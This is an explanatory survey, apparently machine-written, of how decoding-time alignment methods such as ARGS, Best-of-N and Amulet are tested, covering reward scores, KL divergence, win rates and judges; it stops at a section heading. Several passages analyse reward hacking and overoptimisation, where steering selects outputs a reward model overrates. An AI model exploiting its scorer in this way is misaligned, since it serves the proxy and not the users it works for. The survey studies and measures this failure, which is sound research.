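# How decoding-time alignment methods are tested against user preferences across kinds of task

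## What decoding-time alignment is and what its tests must measure

Decoding-time alignment, also called "inference-time" or "test-time" alignment, is a group of methods for fitting a language model's answers to people's preferences while the model generates them. These methods don't change the model's weights, the billions of numbers set during training. Developers more often do change the weights, by collecting people's judgements of sample answers and training the model further until it favours the kinds of answers people preferred. The standard procedure for this is reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), which is expensive and produces one model with the same behaviour for everyone. Decoding-time alignment would let a single copy of a model serve people who want different things.

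*A Survey on Personalized and Pluralistic Preference Alignment in Large Language Models* (Xie, Wu and colleagues, 2025) lists about twenty-five such methods and notes that the field has no generally accepted way to evaluate them. This is partly because of how the methods work and partly because "preference" can mean several different things.

### How a language model picks its words

A language model writes one token at a time, a token being a word or a piece of a word. Given the prompt and the text so far, it computes a number, the logit, for every token in its vocabulary. The softmax function turns the logits into probabilities by exponentiating each one and dividing by the sum of the exponentials. A decoding rule then chooses a token, which is added to the text, and the process repeats. *From Decoding to Meta-Generation* (Welleck, Bertsch and colleagues, 2024) catalogues many such rules.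 Greedy decoding always takes the most probable token, while sampling draws one at random in proportion to the probabilities. The temperature setting divides the logits before the softmax, so values near zero make sampling behave like greedy decoding and values above one make it choose unlikely tokens more often.

The probability of a complete response is the product of the probabilities of its tokens. A highly probable response is not necessarily a good one. Welleck and colleagues cite machine-translation experiments in which an exact search for the most probable output often returned an empty string. Choosing a good response therefore requires more than probability, and decoding-time alignment adds a measure of what people want.

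### Three families of method

Guided decoding adjusts the choice of every token. In *ARGS* (Khanov, Burapacheep and Li, 2024), an early method that later papers often use as a baseline, the base model supplies its k most likely next tokens (ten in the main experiments). A reward model, trained to give higher scores to responses people prefer, scores the text so far with each candidate attached. ARGS adds w times that reward to the base model's own score for the token, then picks the candidate with the highest total or samples among the candidates. If w is zero, the base model generates text as usual.

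A reward model learns from finished responses but here has to grade fragments. Mudgal, Lee and colleagues (2024), in *Controlled Decoding from Language Models*, dealt with this by training a prefix scorer, a model that estimates from a fragment what reward the finished response would earn if the base model completed it alone. They reported significant gains with a small Google model, PaLM 2-XXS. Later results are mixed. Chittepu, Joshi and colleagues (2026), in *Safe Inference-Time Alignment via Lagrangian Reward Augmentation*, ran several token-by-token methods on models of three billion parameters and found the prefix scorer the strongest of them. But *Reward Shaping for (Inference-Time) Alignment* (2026) reports no meaningful improvement from Controlled Decoding on Llama3-8B-Instruct. The output got worse with one reward model and barely changed with another, even after the researchers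 doubled the training data. Success seems to depend heavily on the combination of base model and reward model.

The guide can also be a second language model. *Token-Level Inference-Time Alignment for Vision-Language Models* (2025) multiplies the large model's next-token probabilities by those of a small fine-tuned model, raised to a power that sets the strength of its influence. *Drift* (Kim, Lee and colleagues, 2025) describes a variant that takes two small models, one aligned and one not, and adds the difference between their logits to the large model's logits. The models must then share a token vocabulary, which rules out many pairings.

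In Best-of-N sampling, the base model writes N complete responses to the same prompt without intervention, a reward model grades them, and the user sees the one with the highest grade. This uses the reward model as intended, on whole responses, and it works even where a company sells access to a model without revealing its probabilities. But each answer requires N full generations. Rezk, Pan and colleagues (2025), in *The Reward Model Selection Crisis in Personalized Alignment*, rule the method out for personalised text because of the delay. Ma, Zhang and Zhao (2026), in *Rethinking Personalized Generation*, disagree and build on Best-of-N, although they found that scoring the candidates with a reward model of eight billion parameters is about as computationally demanding as generating them. In an intermediate method, Mudgal and colleagues sample several short continuations, keep the best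 and continue from there. They reached the same reward as ordinary Best-of-N with up to a tenth of the samples.

Context-based methods change the model's input. The developer adds a stated wish, a user profile, or examples of the user's earlier choices or writing to the prompt, and the logits shift because the model is now continuing a different text. In-context learning, which uses the examples, needs no reward model. Xie and colleagues point out that prompts are limited by the fixed length of the context and by profiles that become outdated.

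These families mix freely. *Test-Time Personalization* (2026) describes a set-up in which a personalised model generates N candidates and a personalised reward model chooses among them. Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *REAR*, go further and extract the reward from the context itself. They compute how probable a response is with the user's stated preference in the prompt and how probable it is without. Leaving aside a discount factor, the score is

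(1 − λ) · log p(response | question) + λ · log p(response | question, preference)

When λ is 1, the score is the one the model gives under ordinary prompting, and raising λ above 1 gives the stated preference more weight. In the paper's example, a student who dislikes games asks for enjoyable ways to study mathematics. Several sampled answers suggest games anyway, but the score favours one that proposes studying with others.

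### The distribution that steering aims at

Behind most of the reward-based methods stands one formula. Write p(y | x) for the probability that the base model gives response y to prompt x, r(x, y) for the reward and w for the weight on the reward. The target distribution q is

q(y | x) = p(y | x) · exp(w · r(x, y)) / Z(x)

where Z(x) is the sum of the numerator over all possible responses and makes the probabilities add up to one. Authors differ in notation, and many write 1/β in place of w.

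Suppose three possible responses have base probabilities 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1 and rewards 0, 1 and 2, and w is 1. The multipliers are e⁰ = 1, e¹ ≈ 2.72 and e² ≈ 7.39. Multiplying each base probability by its multiplier gives 0.6, about 0.82 and about 0.74. Dividing these by their sum, 2.15, gives new probabilities of roughly 0.28, 0.38 and 0.34. The second response is now more likely than the third, despite its lower reward, because the base model gave it three times the probability. At w = 3, the third response would have a probability of about 0.86.

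The formula exactly maximises the average reward minus a penalty for moving away from the base model. The penalty is the KL divergence divided by w, where the divergence measures how far the steered distribution has moved from the original. In the example, the average reward rises from 0.5 to 1.06 at a divergence of 0.30, for a net value of 0.77. Always giving the third response would bring a reward of 2 but a divergence of 2.30, for a net value of −0.30. The penalty exists because reward models are imperfect, and pushing their scores too high eventually harms the quality they are meant to measure.

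Guided decoding can only approximate this target. The correct multiplier for a single token would be the average of exp(w · r) over every way the base model might finish the response, and Chittepu and colleagues note that nobody can compute it. Methods that exponentiate the expected reward instead will undervalue tokens that can lead to a few excellent responses. For example, if a token leads with equal odds to finished responses with rewards 0 and 2, the correct multiplier at w = 1 is 4.19, but exponentiating the expected reward gives 2.72.

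Under Best-of-N with N = 4, the three responses above would reach the user with probabilities of about 0.13, 0.53 and 0.34. This distribution differs from the tilted one but shifts in the same direction, and *Test-time reward-guided alignment of language models by importance sampling on pre-logit space* (2025) cites a proof that the two objectives coincide asymptotically. In the comparison by Chittepu and colleagues, Best-of-N balanced helpfulness and harmlessness better than the other decoding-time methods, though a method that retrained the model did better than Best-of-N.

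### Where the reward comes from

People find it easier to choose between two answers than to put a number on one, so most preference data consist of preference pairs: two responses to one prompt, with a record of which the person preferred. The Bradley-Terry model, which two statisticians published in 1952, turns such choices into scores. It assumes that every response has a hidden value r and that

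P(A preferred to B) = 1 / (1 + exp(−(r(A) − r(B))))

When the two values are equal, people are equally likely to choose either response. When A's value is higher by 1, they choose A about 73 per cent of the time, and when it is higher by 2, about 88 per cent. Training adjusts the reward model to make the recorded choices as probable as possible under this rule.

The formula uses only differences between scores. Adding ten to every score for a given prompt changes no prediction, so the data cannot determine where zero lies, as Ma and colleagues point out. The arbitrary zero does not affect choices among candidates for one prompt, but it does affect any claim that a method raised the average reward by a certain percentage. Doubling all the rewards does not change which candidate Best-of-N picks, but it makes guided decoding with the same w steer twice as hard.

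Sriraman and Block (2026), in *Revisiting the (Sub)Optimality of Best-of-N for Inference-Time Alignment*, argue that if researchers only ever observe comparisons, it is unclear whether any true numerical reward exists beyond the ordering. They prefer to judge methods by win rate, the share of comparisons in which the method's response beats another response, with ties counting half. An earlier theoretical analysis found Best-of-N suboptimal in expected reward, but Sriraman and Block prove that it is optimal in win rate when N is well chosen.

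The model also assigns each response a single value for all readers. Suppose 60 per cent of annotators always choose the short answer and 40 per cent always choose the long one. The best fit to their pooled choices gives short answers a reward about 0.4 higher, as if all annotators mildly preferred them, although each annotator always chooses the same length. A method that maximises this reward gives everyone short answers.

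### What "without retraining" leaves out

Decoding-time alignment often requires some training beforehand, although papers on it tend to advertise that they avoid retraining. They do avoid retraining the base model during use. For their main experiments, Khanov and colleagues first fine-tuned a seven-billion-parameter LLaMA model on the preferred responses from a public dataset of 112,000 training examples, then trained a reward model from the fine-tuned model. They also tried the original, untuned LLaMA and saw similar gains. Mudgal and colleagues trained their prefix scorer. *PAD* (2024) requires no training of the model that writes, but it needs a personalised reward model. A small language model used as a guide must also be fine-tuned. *Token-Level Inference-Time Alignment for Vision-Language Models* justifies this on the ground that tuning a model of one or seven billion parameters is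 feasible where tuning one of seventy billion may not be. The ranker that Ma and colleagues propose has only one to thirty million parameters, but it also learns from examples. Some methods, such as CoPe, fit a small add-on set of weights, called an adapter, for each user.

Some methods, most obviously prompting, need no training. *Alignment-Aware Decoding* (2025) describes another, Amulet, which treats each token as a step in an online learning problem and adjusts the output to a stated preference during generation. The REAR score above also needs only the base model's own probabilities. Such methods can strengthen a tendency the model already has, but they cannot add information about a user that is missing from both the model and the prompt.

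A test should account for the work that must be repeated for each new user. Some methods train a reward model once for everyone, while others need a separate adapter or several hundred new preference pairs for each person. A comparison that ignores this difference favors the method that needs more data.

### Three meanings of "user preference"

The oldest target is what most people prefer. Khanov and colleagues used a dataset that records which of two replies crowd workers found more helpful and harmless. A reward model trained on it approximates the workers' collective preferences.

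Other work targets a named attribute, such as concision or a cheerful tone. The developer knows in advance what to reward, and the user states a preference or adjusts a setting. Some attributes are almost trivial to measure. In one experiment, Mudgal and colleagues used response length, which can be counted directly, as the reward.

Individual taste is a harder case. Rezk and colleagues distinguish known objectives, which come with their own reward models, from preferences that a system must infer from sparse data on a person's behaviour. Kim and colleagues observe that people are often poor at describing what they like. Records of their choices are also limited. PRISM, a widely used collection of real people's choices between chatbot answers, has fewer than twenty examples per user on average. Xie and colleagues note that the same person may also want different styles on different occasions.

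In *Personalized RewardBench*, Ma, Gao and colleagues (2026) tried to isolate the difference between general quality and personal taste. They generated pairs of answers to personal questions, one written to meet the points the user cared about and the other written to avoid them. Human annotators rated both kinds highly for general quality, giving the fitting answers about 4.9 to 5.0 out of five and the others 4.3 to 4.7. On the user's own points, they gave the fitting answers about 4.9 and the others about 1.5. The best of the models tested as scorers picked the fitting answer in 75.94 per cent of pairs in its strongest subject area, where guessing would give 50 per cent.

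The scorers did not see the user's profile, so that figure shows that a general sense of quality goes some way towards satisfying a particular person. The benchmark paper attributes the above-chance result partly to an overlap between personal and universal wishes. The small gap in general quality may also have contributed to it.

### Text that nobody has judged

The central difficulty in testing decoding-time alignment is that existing preference data doesn't cover the answers a new method writes. A dataset may record that a user preferred answer A to answer B, but if the new method writes answer C for the same prompt, the dataset contains no judgment of C. That user was probably an anonymous volunteer in a study that closed long ago. Kim and colleagues call it practically impossible to find annotators for newly generated outputs, and they conclude that proper evaluation would mean going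 back to the same users for feedback.

The difficulty is greater for some targets than for others. If the aim is to please most people, a new sample of people can judge the responses. In *DARC* (2026), five annotators judged each item without knowing which system had written it. If the aim is to express a named attribute, anyone who understands the attribute can judge whether it is present. In *Personalized Alignment of Language Models with Human Value Profiles* (2026), 51 participants rated how strongly responses expressed particular values. If the aim is to suit one user's own taste, only that user can judge whether a response does, and even a careful rating by someone else measures something different.

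Researchers have therefore turned to substitutes, and most published results rest on one or more of the following.

- Reward-model scores are available at once for any new text, though they are circular when the model that steered the output also grades it.
- Language-model judges stand in for people and compare the new output with a rival, usually to produce a win rate.
- Held-out human choices are preference pairs that the method has not seen, and the test is whether its scoring ranks the preferred response higher.
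- Texts that the user wrote allow a direct comparison with the method's version, commonly through ROUGE, a family of scores for word overlap.
- Simulated users, live participants and public votes supply reactions to the new text itself, from a language model playing a person or from actual people.

Testing a method on held-out choices avoids the problem of judging new text, because the method doesn't generate any. But Rezk and colleagues state that a method may rank existing responses correctly and still write something quite unlike what the user would have written.

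Which substitute is available depends largely on the kind of task.

| Kind of task | Example from the tests | What there is to check against |
|---|---|---|
| Open-ended chat | Replies to assistant-style requests (Khanov and colleagues) | Crowd workers' choices between two replies |
| Summarising | Summaries of Reddit posts (Mudgal and colleagues) | Annotators' choices between two summaries |
| Writing in a user's voice | Titles for researchers' abstracts (Rezk and colleagues) | The title the author gave |
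| Personal advice | Questions on lifestyle and personal development (*Personalized RewardBench*) | A list of points the user cared about |
| Role-play and stated preferences | Answers that must respect a character or a wish (Zhang and colleagues) | The description in the prompt |
| Mathematics | Reasoning problems, also in *REAR* | The correct answer |
| Refusing harmful requests | Prompts from a safety dataset (Chittepu and colleagues) | Separate judgements of helpfulness and harm |

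Mathematics differs from the other tasks in the table because a correct answer does not vary with the reader. Some papers include it to show that their method generalises beyond taste. Results are also hard to compare across the table's rows. Chat tests typically report a win rate and title-writing tests report word overlap, so when a method appears to do well at one and badly at the other, the difference could come from the task, the metric or both.

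## Scores from reward models

Researchers most often test decoding-time alignment with a reward model rather than human raters. They take prompts from a public preference dataset, generate answers with and without the method, and score both sets with the reward model. They report the mean reward of each set, or the share of prompts on which the method's answer scored higher, usually with some measure of whether the text stayed varied and on topic. Often the same reward model both steers the decoding and scores the answers.

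### Mean reward, diversity and coherence

Khanov and colleagues tested ARGS on prompts from HH-RLHF, Anthropic's dataset of crowd workers' choices between two replies. The model answered each prompt with up to 128 tokens. They calculated the mean reward for these answers using the same reward model that had guided the decoding. That reward model agreed with the crowd workers on 74.58 per cent of validation pairs.

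The tests also measured the diversity and coherence of the text itself. Diversity is higher when a text repeats itself less. For runs of two, three and four tokens, it divides the number of different runs by the total number of runs, then multiplies the three fractions. A text that never repeats a pair of tokens scores 1. Coherence compares numerical representations of the prompt and the reply, so replies that stay on the prompt's subject score higher.

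The results below are for the fine-tuned seven-billion-parameter model. The last column comes from a separate check in which GPT-4 compared the greedy version of ARGS with each older decoding rule on 300 prompts.

| Decoding rule | Mean reward | Diversity | Coherence | ARGS wins or ties, per GPT-4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Greedy | 5.73 | 0.619 | 0.544 | 64.33% |
| Top-k sampling (only the 40 likeliest tokens) | 5.48 | 0.783 | 0.551 | 54.33% |
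| Nucleus sampling (only the tokens that make up the top 95% of probability) | 5.12 | 0.813 | 0.542 | 55.33% |
| Contrastive search (avoids tokens too similar to the text so far) | 5.25 | 0.824 | 0.470 | 62.00% |
| ARGS, greedy | 6.87 | 0.670 | 0.526 | |
| ARGS, sampling | 6.56 | 0.772 | 0.525 | |

The main result reported for ARGS was a 19.56 per cent rise in mean reward over greedy decoding. That percentage means little because the zero point of reward scores is arbitrary. If ten were added to every score, the rise would be about 7 per cent. The difference of 1.14 points is easier to interpret. Under the Bradley-Terry rule, a gap of that size corresponds to people choosing the higher-scoring reply about 76 per cent of the time. ARGS had a smaller advantage when GPT-4 judged the replies, even with ties counted in favour of ARGS.

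The reward model and GPT-4 also rank the older decoding rules differently. Greedy decoding has the highest mean reward of the four, but it was the easiest to beat in GPT-4's comparisons. With 300 prompts, each percentage has a sampling error of about three points, so chance is unlikely to explain the ten-point gap between greedy decoding and top-k sampling.

Diversity and coherence scores detect only gross failures. In one of the paper's examples, a user asks about materials for winter gloves, and the ARGS reply calls leather gloves durable three times. A false claim about gloves could also score as high on coherence as a true one.

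The researchers chose the reward weight w that gave the highest mean reward on validation data, so the reward model used for grading was also used to set the strength of the steering. Raising w increased the mean reward up to a point and then lowered it. They suspect that a high weight favours tokens with an immediate reward at the expense of the whole reply.

The ARGS paper also compares its method with two ways of retraining the model, using a second dataset and smaller models. ARGS had a mean reward of 5.98, against 5.88 for PPO, the usual reinforcement learning algorithm in RLHF, and 5.65 for DPO, which trains directly on preference pairs. The gap between ARGS and PPO is tiny, corresponding to a predicted preference for ARGS of about 52.5 per cent. DPO was at a disadvantage because it did not use the reward model that produced the scores.

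### Trade-off curves

When a method steers with two rewards, a single mean doesn't show how much of one reward it loses to gain more of the other. Researchers usually combine the rewards as a · r₁ + (1 − a) · r₂, repeat the test for several values of a, and plot the mean of one reward against the mean of the other. One method is better than another if its curve lies further out, meaning it achieves more of the second reward at any given level of the first. If the curves cross, the better method depends on how much of each reward the user wants. An advantage of the curve over a weighted total is that doubling the units of one reward moves the points along the curve and changes the axis labels, but doesn't change the curve's shape.

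Mudgal and colleagues studied the trade-off between length and helpful, harmless dialogue by plotting each against the KL divergence from the base model. Steering towards helpfulness and harmlessness alone also made the replies longer. When the researchers added a length penalty, the replies stayed near their original length, but the win rate, as judged by a larger model, PaLM 2-L, fell. Some of the original gain therefore came with the extra words, though the curves don't show whether the longer replies were more helpful or the judge favoured length.

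Unlike most rewards, length can be counted directly. If the two axes of a plot are scores from the same reward models that steered the decoding, both scores may be inflated, and a curve that lies further out may only mean that the method exploits both reward models more efficiently.

### Reward against KL divergence

Researchers plot a single reward or win rate against KL divergence. Mudgal and colleagues treat divergence as a rough measure of damage to the model's other abilities and of overoptimisation. They vary the strength of each method and prefer the one that achieves the highest reward or win rate at a given divergence. They consider only divergences below 10, because beyond that the steered models showed clear signs of overfitting to the reward.

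For Best-of-N, researchers rarely measure the divergence. They use a formula instead:

KL ≤ log N − (N − 1)/N

The divergence formula follows from ranking the base model's possible responses by reward, where u is the share of its output that ranks below a given response. For a single random sample, u is equally likely to fall anywhere between 0 and 1. For the best of N samples, u has density N · u^(N−1), because any of the N samples could be the best and the other N − 1 must all rank below it. The divergence is the average of log(N · u^(N−1)) under that density. The average of log u is −1/N, so the divergence is log N − (N − 1)/N.

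With natural logarithms, the bound is in nats. For N = 16, log N is 2.773 and the fraction is 0.938, so the bound is about 1.84 nats. For N = 64, it is about 3.17 nats, so quadrupling the number of samples adds only about 1.34 nats.

The derivation assumes that no two samples tie. But the base model may write the same response several times, and then Best-of-N moves the distribution less. Beirami, Agarwal and colleagues (2024), in *Theoretical guarantees on the best-of-n alignment policy*, proved that the formula is an upper bound in general. In the earlier example with base probabilities of 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1, Best-of-4 has a true divergence of 0.52 nats, while the formula gives 0.64. Plots that use the formula for Best-of-N and measured values for other methods will, if anything, make Best-of-N look worse than it is.

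Mudgal and colleagues' intermediate method builds a reply in blocks, picking the best of K short continuations for each one. They apply the bound to each block and multiply by the number of blocks. With K = 6, each block adds at most 0.96 nats of divergence, so a three-block reply has at most 2.88, close to the bound of 2.93 for Best-of-50. When the reward was length, K = 6 and Best-of-50 reached very similar lengths and divergences.

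The ranking of methods changed with the reward. For length, token-by-token guidance gave a better trade-off than DPO. For helpfulness and harmlessness, with PaLM 2-L as the judge, it improved little on the other methods. The blockwise version did much better but still fell short of Best-of-N. This may be because the prefix scorer was less accurate than the reward model used to train it. The scorer ranked the preferred reply higher in 63.1 per cent of test pairs, compared with 70.9 per cent for the reward model.

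KL divergence is a questionable measure for comparing the amount of optimisation between methods, and Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022) recommend against using it this way in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*. They found that reinforcement learning produces far more KL divergence than Best-of-N for a similar effect. They also point out that some changes shift the output distribution a long way without affecting the reward, while a small, well-aimed change can alter behaviour substantially.

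A small divergence from the base model isn't always desirable either, because the setting that stays closer can serve the user worse. In an example from *Reward Shaping for (Inference-Time) Alignment*, the base model answers a political question with a left-leaning response 90 per cent of the time and a neutral one 10 per cent of the time. The user values these responses at 1 and 2. Steering with those values at w = 1 raises the neutral share to 23 per cent. Steering with exaggerated values of 0 and 3 raises it to 69 per cent, which increases the user's average value from 1.23 to 1.69 and the divergence from about 0.07 to 1.00 nats.

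### Overoptimisation

Gao and colleagues also made the standard measurements of what happens when models are steered too far. Collecting enough human judgements would have been too expensive, so they used a reward model with six billion parameters in place of people. This "gold" model labelled 100,000 pairs of responses. They trained smaller proxy reward models on 90 per cent of those labels, then steered GPT-3-type models with a proxy and graded the results with the gold model.

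The proxy score kept rising as the steering got stronger, but the gold score rose, peaked and fell. For Best-of-N, the gold score followed

R(d) = d · (α − β · d)

where d is the square root of the KL divergence, and α and β depend on the proxy. The peak is at d = α/(2β), and the gain is back to zero at d = α/β. Because d is a square root, the gain disappears at four times the divergence of the peak, and beyond that the steered model is worse than the base model. Gao and colleagues chose the formula from experiments with N up to 1,000, then tested it up to N = 60,000, or about 10 nats.

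Larger proxies and more data gave better gold scores. With fewer than about 2,000 comparisons, the proxies were barely better than chance. A larger base model gained less from steering, but its gold score peaked at almost the same divergence.

Selection is part of the explanation. Suppose the proxy score is the sum of true quality and independent random noise, both normally distributed with equal variance. A response that scores 2 points above average on the proxy will then, on average, be only 1 point above average in true quality, and noise accounts for the other point. Noise of this kind would never make true quality fall as the proxy score rose. True quality did fall, so the proxies' errors must have been worse than this kind of noise.

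Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, repeated the exercise with newer models and asked how much steering a given amount of preference data can support. Their gold model has 70 billion parameters, and their proxies have between 0.6 and 4 billion. They sampled 600 responses to each of 1,000 prompts, which gave up to 300,000 comparisons. With M comparisons and a divergence budget of K, the achievable gain was roughly proportional to

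√min(log M, K)

The fit was close, with R² between 97 and 99 per cent, and it held for both Best-of-N and tilting the distribution directly. Stronger steering helps only until K reaches about log M, after which the proxy doesn't contain enough information to guide the choice. Ten times as many comparisons therefore allow K to rise by only about 2.3 nats, which for Best-of-N means about ten times as many samples.

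Both of these studies still use a reward model as the gold standard, so they measure how poorly one model's scores predict another's. *From Curiosity to Caution* (2026) uses a firmer check, accuracy on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems with known answers. As N grew, the accuracy of ordinary Best-of-N rose and then fell, while accuracy under a more pessimistic way of scoring the candidates kept rising. So the rise and fall is not an artefact of using one reward model to grade another.

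*Best-of-N Test-Time Steering Can Lead to Reward Hacking in Vision-Language-Action Models* (2026) reports that in robot control, as in text, larger values of N favour candidates with inflated scores. The researchers tried "soft" Best-of-N, which picks a candidate at random but gives higher-scoring ones better odds. At N = 75 this helped only modestly, and no single setting was best both for completing tasks safely and for avoiding violations of the safety constraints.

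### Why self-scoring can't detect an exploited scorer

A method can raise the score of the reward model that steers it by improving the responses or by finding responses that the reward model overrates. Drawing more samples or giving the reward a higher weight does not show which has happened, because both raise the score further.

When the same reward model both selects and grades responses, best-of-N win rates near 100 per cent are expected for large N, however bad the model is. Suppose a reward model gives every response a random score. Using it to pick the best of N responses does nothing for the user, and the true win rate against the base model is 50 per cent. If the same model then scores the chosen response against one fresh response from the base model, each of the N + 1 responses is equally likely to have the highest score, so the fresh one wins with probability 1/(N + 1). The self-scored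 win rate is therefore N/(N + 1), which is 94 per cent for N = 16 and 98.5 per cent for N = 64.

This calculation holds only if the grader gives the same text the same random number each time, as a real reward model does with its scores. A second scorer with its own random numbers would give a win rate of 50 per cent, which would reveal the failure.

Self-scoring is still useful for finding bugs. If a guided decoder fails to raise its own reward, something is wrong with its search or the way it scores fragments, as the decline of ARGS at high weights suggests. But a higher score is evidence only that the steering works mechanically.

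### What an independent scorer repairs

Grading answers with a separate scorer removes the gain that comes from quirks of the reward model used for steering. Lin and Zhang (2026), in *Gradient-Guided Reward Optimization for Inference-time Alignment*, steered Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct with one reward model and had Gemini 2.5 Pro grade the answers to HH-RLHF prompts. The unsteered model scored 8.03, ARGS 8.12 and Best-of-64 8.67. SEA, which pushes the logits in the direction that raises the reward, scored 7.34, which Lin and Zhang attribute to incoherent text. The small gain for ARGS contrasts with the headline result in its original paper, though the base model, reward model and scale all differ.

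The benefit depends on how far the two scorers' errors overlap. Wang, Liu and Koike-Akino (2026), in *Temper and Tilt Lead to SLOP*, analyse this for several scorers that vote on a question with two possible answers. Each scorer's evidence for the right answer has an average of 1 and a standard deviation of σ, and the errors of any two scorers have correlation η. With the best weights, m scorers together are right with probability

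Φ(√(m / (σ²(1 + η(m − 1)))))

where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution. With σ = 1, one scorer is right 84 per cent of the time. Ten scorers with unrelated errors are right 99.9 per cent of the time. With a correlation of 0.5, ten scorers manage only 91 per cent, and no number of them can exceed about 92 per cent. The same logic applies to a single outside grader. A reward model trained on the same preference pairs as the one that steered will probably share many of its errors, even if it is a separate model.

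Wang and colleagues also propose weighting the scorers before steering, using a few examples that have trusted scores. This works best where trusted scores are easy to get, as with mathematics problems that have a known answer. For personal taste, the trusted scores would have to come from the user.

Even when the errors are unrelated, the outside scorer may measure the wrong thing, such as what most people like when the method is meant to suit one person.

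Amulet has no reward model to exploit. For each token, it compares the probabilities the base model gives with and without the user's stated preference in the prompt, then repeatedly shifts the distribution towards the tokens that the preference made more likely. Zhang, Bai and colleagues (2025) graded the results with a separate reward model, ArmoRM-8B, using only its score for following instructions.

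The Amulet paper tested four models (Mistral-7B, Qwen2-7B, Llama-3.1-8B and Llama-2-7B) on questions from four datasets (HelpSteer, Truthful QA, UltraChat and Personal Preference Eval). In the main results, the user wanted creative, uplifting, concise or verbose answers, which gives 64 combinations of model, dataset and preference. Amulet scored best in 75 per cent of them. Linear Alignment, an earlier method that makes a single adjustment from the same kind of comparison, was best in 20 per cent, and putting the preference in the prompt was best in 2 per cent.

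The average hides a wide spread between preferences. The last two columns below show the mean score for the unsteered model, then for Amulet.

| Preference | Settings in which Amulet scored best | Llama-3.1-8B | Qwen2-7B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Creative | 93.8% | 0.33 → 0.56 | 0.33 → 0.37 |
| Uplifting | 81.2% | 0.37 → 0.52 | 0.38 → 0.42 |
| Concise | 75% | 0.38 → 0.57 | 0.41 → 0.55 |
| Verbose | 50% | 0.30 → 0.44 | 0.31 → 0.30 |

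Each percentage in the table is based on only 16 settings, and a win by 0.01 counts as much as a win by 0.2. For verbose answers on Qwen2-7B, Amulet did slightly worse than no steering.

It's unclear how much of the spread comes from Amulet and how much from ArmoRM. When GPT-4o judged the answers, verbose and concise swapped places, making concise the weakest preference, although Amulet still beat Linear Alignment on it in 61.7 per cent of comparisons. The researchers also used ArmoRM's scores to choose some of Amulet's settings, in experiments with Llama-3.1-8B and the creative preference, the model and the preference on which Amulet later did best. ArmoRM therefore influenced the method, though far less than a reward model that steers every token.

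Amulet can over-optimize even though it works without a reward model. Most runs scored best with 40 to 80 rounds of adjustment per token, and more rounds lowered the scores. Zhang, Bai and colleagues suggest that the method was overfitting to its own estimate of the preference, which only approximates what the user wants.

### Expected reward or win rate

Even with a perfect grader, researchers would have to choose between reporting the average reward and reporting how often the steered response is better. The two measures can lead to opposite conclusions about the same method, and a recent theoretical dispute about Best-of-N depends on this difference.

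Huang, Block and colleagues (2025), in *Is Best-of-N the Best of Them?*, studied expected reward, assuming that the reward model's squared error averages a small number ε² over the base model's normal output. This allows large errors on rare responses. For example, the score of a response with probability 3/N can be wrong by ε · √(N/3) without the average exceeding ε². With N samples, the chance of drawing that response at least once is over 95 per cent. If it is drawn and its score is too high by that much, Best-of-N will choose it. In their construction, the loss in true reward is at least about 0.95 · ε · √(N/32), so quadrupling N doubles the guaranteed loss. They proposed a more complicated method that penalises unlikely responses and proved that it avoids the problem.

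Sriraman and Block accept that this can happen but dispute how the error and the loss are measured. (Block co-wrote both papers.) Rescaling the scores changes the squared error but not which response Best-of-N chooses. They therefore define the error, ε, as the chance that the reward model and the true reward disagree about which of two ordinary responses from the base model is better, with a disagreement about a tie counting half. They measure the loss in win rate against the base model.

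A win rate ignores the size of a mistake. A response that is slightly worse than its rival loses one comparison, and so does a disastrous one. The rare, hugely overrated responses in the earlier argument therefore do much less damage. Leaving out constant factors, Sriraman and Block prove that the win rate of Best-of-N falls short of an ideal policy's by at most

N · ε · log(1/ε) + (a term for what N samples cannot reach)

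The first term is the loss from reward hacking and grows with N. The second shrinks as N grows, because more samples are more likely to include the responses the ideal policy would write. The best N balances the two. They also prove that well-tuned Best-of-N is optimal in the sense that any other way of choosing from the base model's samples with the same reward model will, in some cases, do no better, apart from a logarithmic factor.

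The result assumes a true reward that ranks all responses, so it doesn't cover a group of users who disagree. N also has to be tuned, which requires some outside knowledge of quality. The comparison is with the base model's own responses. For a different opponent, such as a stronger model, the loss from reward hacking is multiplied by a factor L, the largest ratio of the opponent's probability for a response to the base model's. If the stronger model often writes answers that the base model almost never would, L is so large that the guarantee is useless.

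The guarantee is also weak at realistic error rates. The ARGS reward model disagreed with crowd workers on about a quarter of pairs. If ε were 0.25, the first term would already be 1.39 at N = 4, which is more than the largest possible fall in win rate, 1. This comparison is rough, because some of the disagreement comes from inconsistency among the workers and the theorem omits constants. The theorem shows how the risk grows with N, but it gives no useful guarantee for Best-of-64 with the reward models in use.

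Because too large an N remains harmful, Sriraman and Block propose drawing N samples and choosing at random from the N/M highest-scoring ones. With N = 64 and M = 16, for instance, the user gets one of the top four responses. The harm from reward hacking then depends on M and no longer grows with N. Someone still has to choose M, and Sriraman and Block expect ordinary Best-of-N to remain more popular.

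All of this concerns the win rate under the true reward. The theorem doesn't apply to a win rate computed with the steering model, because that rate approaches 100 per cent even for a random scorer.

Whether expected reward or win rate is the better measure depends on the kind of task. In mathematics, where an answer is either right or wrong, both give the same ranking, so the two papers no longer disagree. For open-ended chat, where the data are only choices between replies, a win rate requires fewer assumptions than an average. For refusing harmful requests, the size of a failure matters. If a method makes 90 of 100 answers better by 0.1 points and the other 10 worse by 5 points, its win rate is 90 per cent, but its average reward falls by 0.41 points. Reporting only the win rate would be misleading if those ten answers contained dangerous instructions.

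## Verdicts from language models used as judges

Most language-model judges are large commercial models. Researchers can instruct them in ordinary language, without training anything first, to assess whether an answer suits someone who likes jokes or someone who wants only the facts. A reward model can only apply the standard it learned from its training data.

### How researchers instruct a judge

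In pairwise judging, the model picks the better of two answers or declares a tie, so a method's win rate depends partly on what it is compared against. In rubric judging, the model checks one answer against written criteria, either scoring it on a scale or answering yes-or-no questions. Rubric scores let researchers compare many methods without pairing each with every other, but the scores tend to cluster near the top of the scale.

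The judge also needs information about what the user wants. The simplest instruction names an attribute, such as humour. A rubric lists what a good answer to one particular question should contain. Some researchers give the judge a persona, a description of the user's age, job, opinions or habits, and have it infer the user's preferences from that. Others supply past choices. For example, *PERSONAJUDGE* (2026) gives the judge examples of one evaluator's earlier judgements.

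Personas leave many of a user's preferences to guesswork. Dong, Hu and Collier (2024) call this problem persona sparsity in *Can LLM be a Personalized Judge?*, pointing out that knowing someone is a doctor reveals little about what they like to drink.

### How PAD steers towards a stated preference

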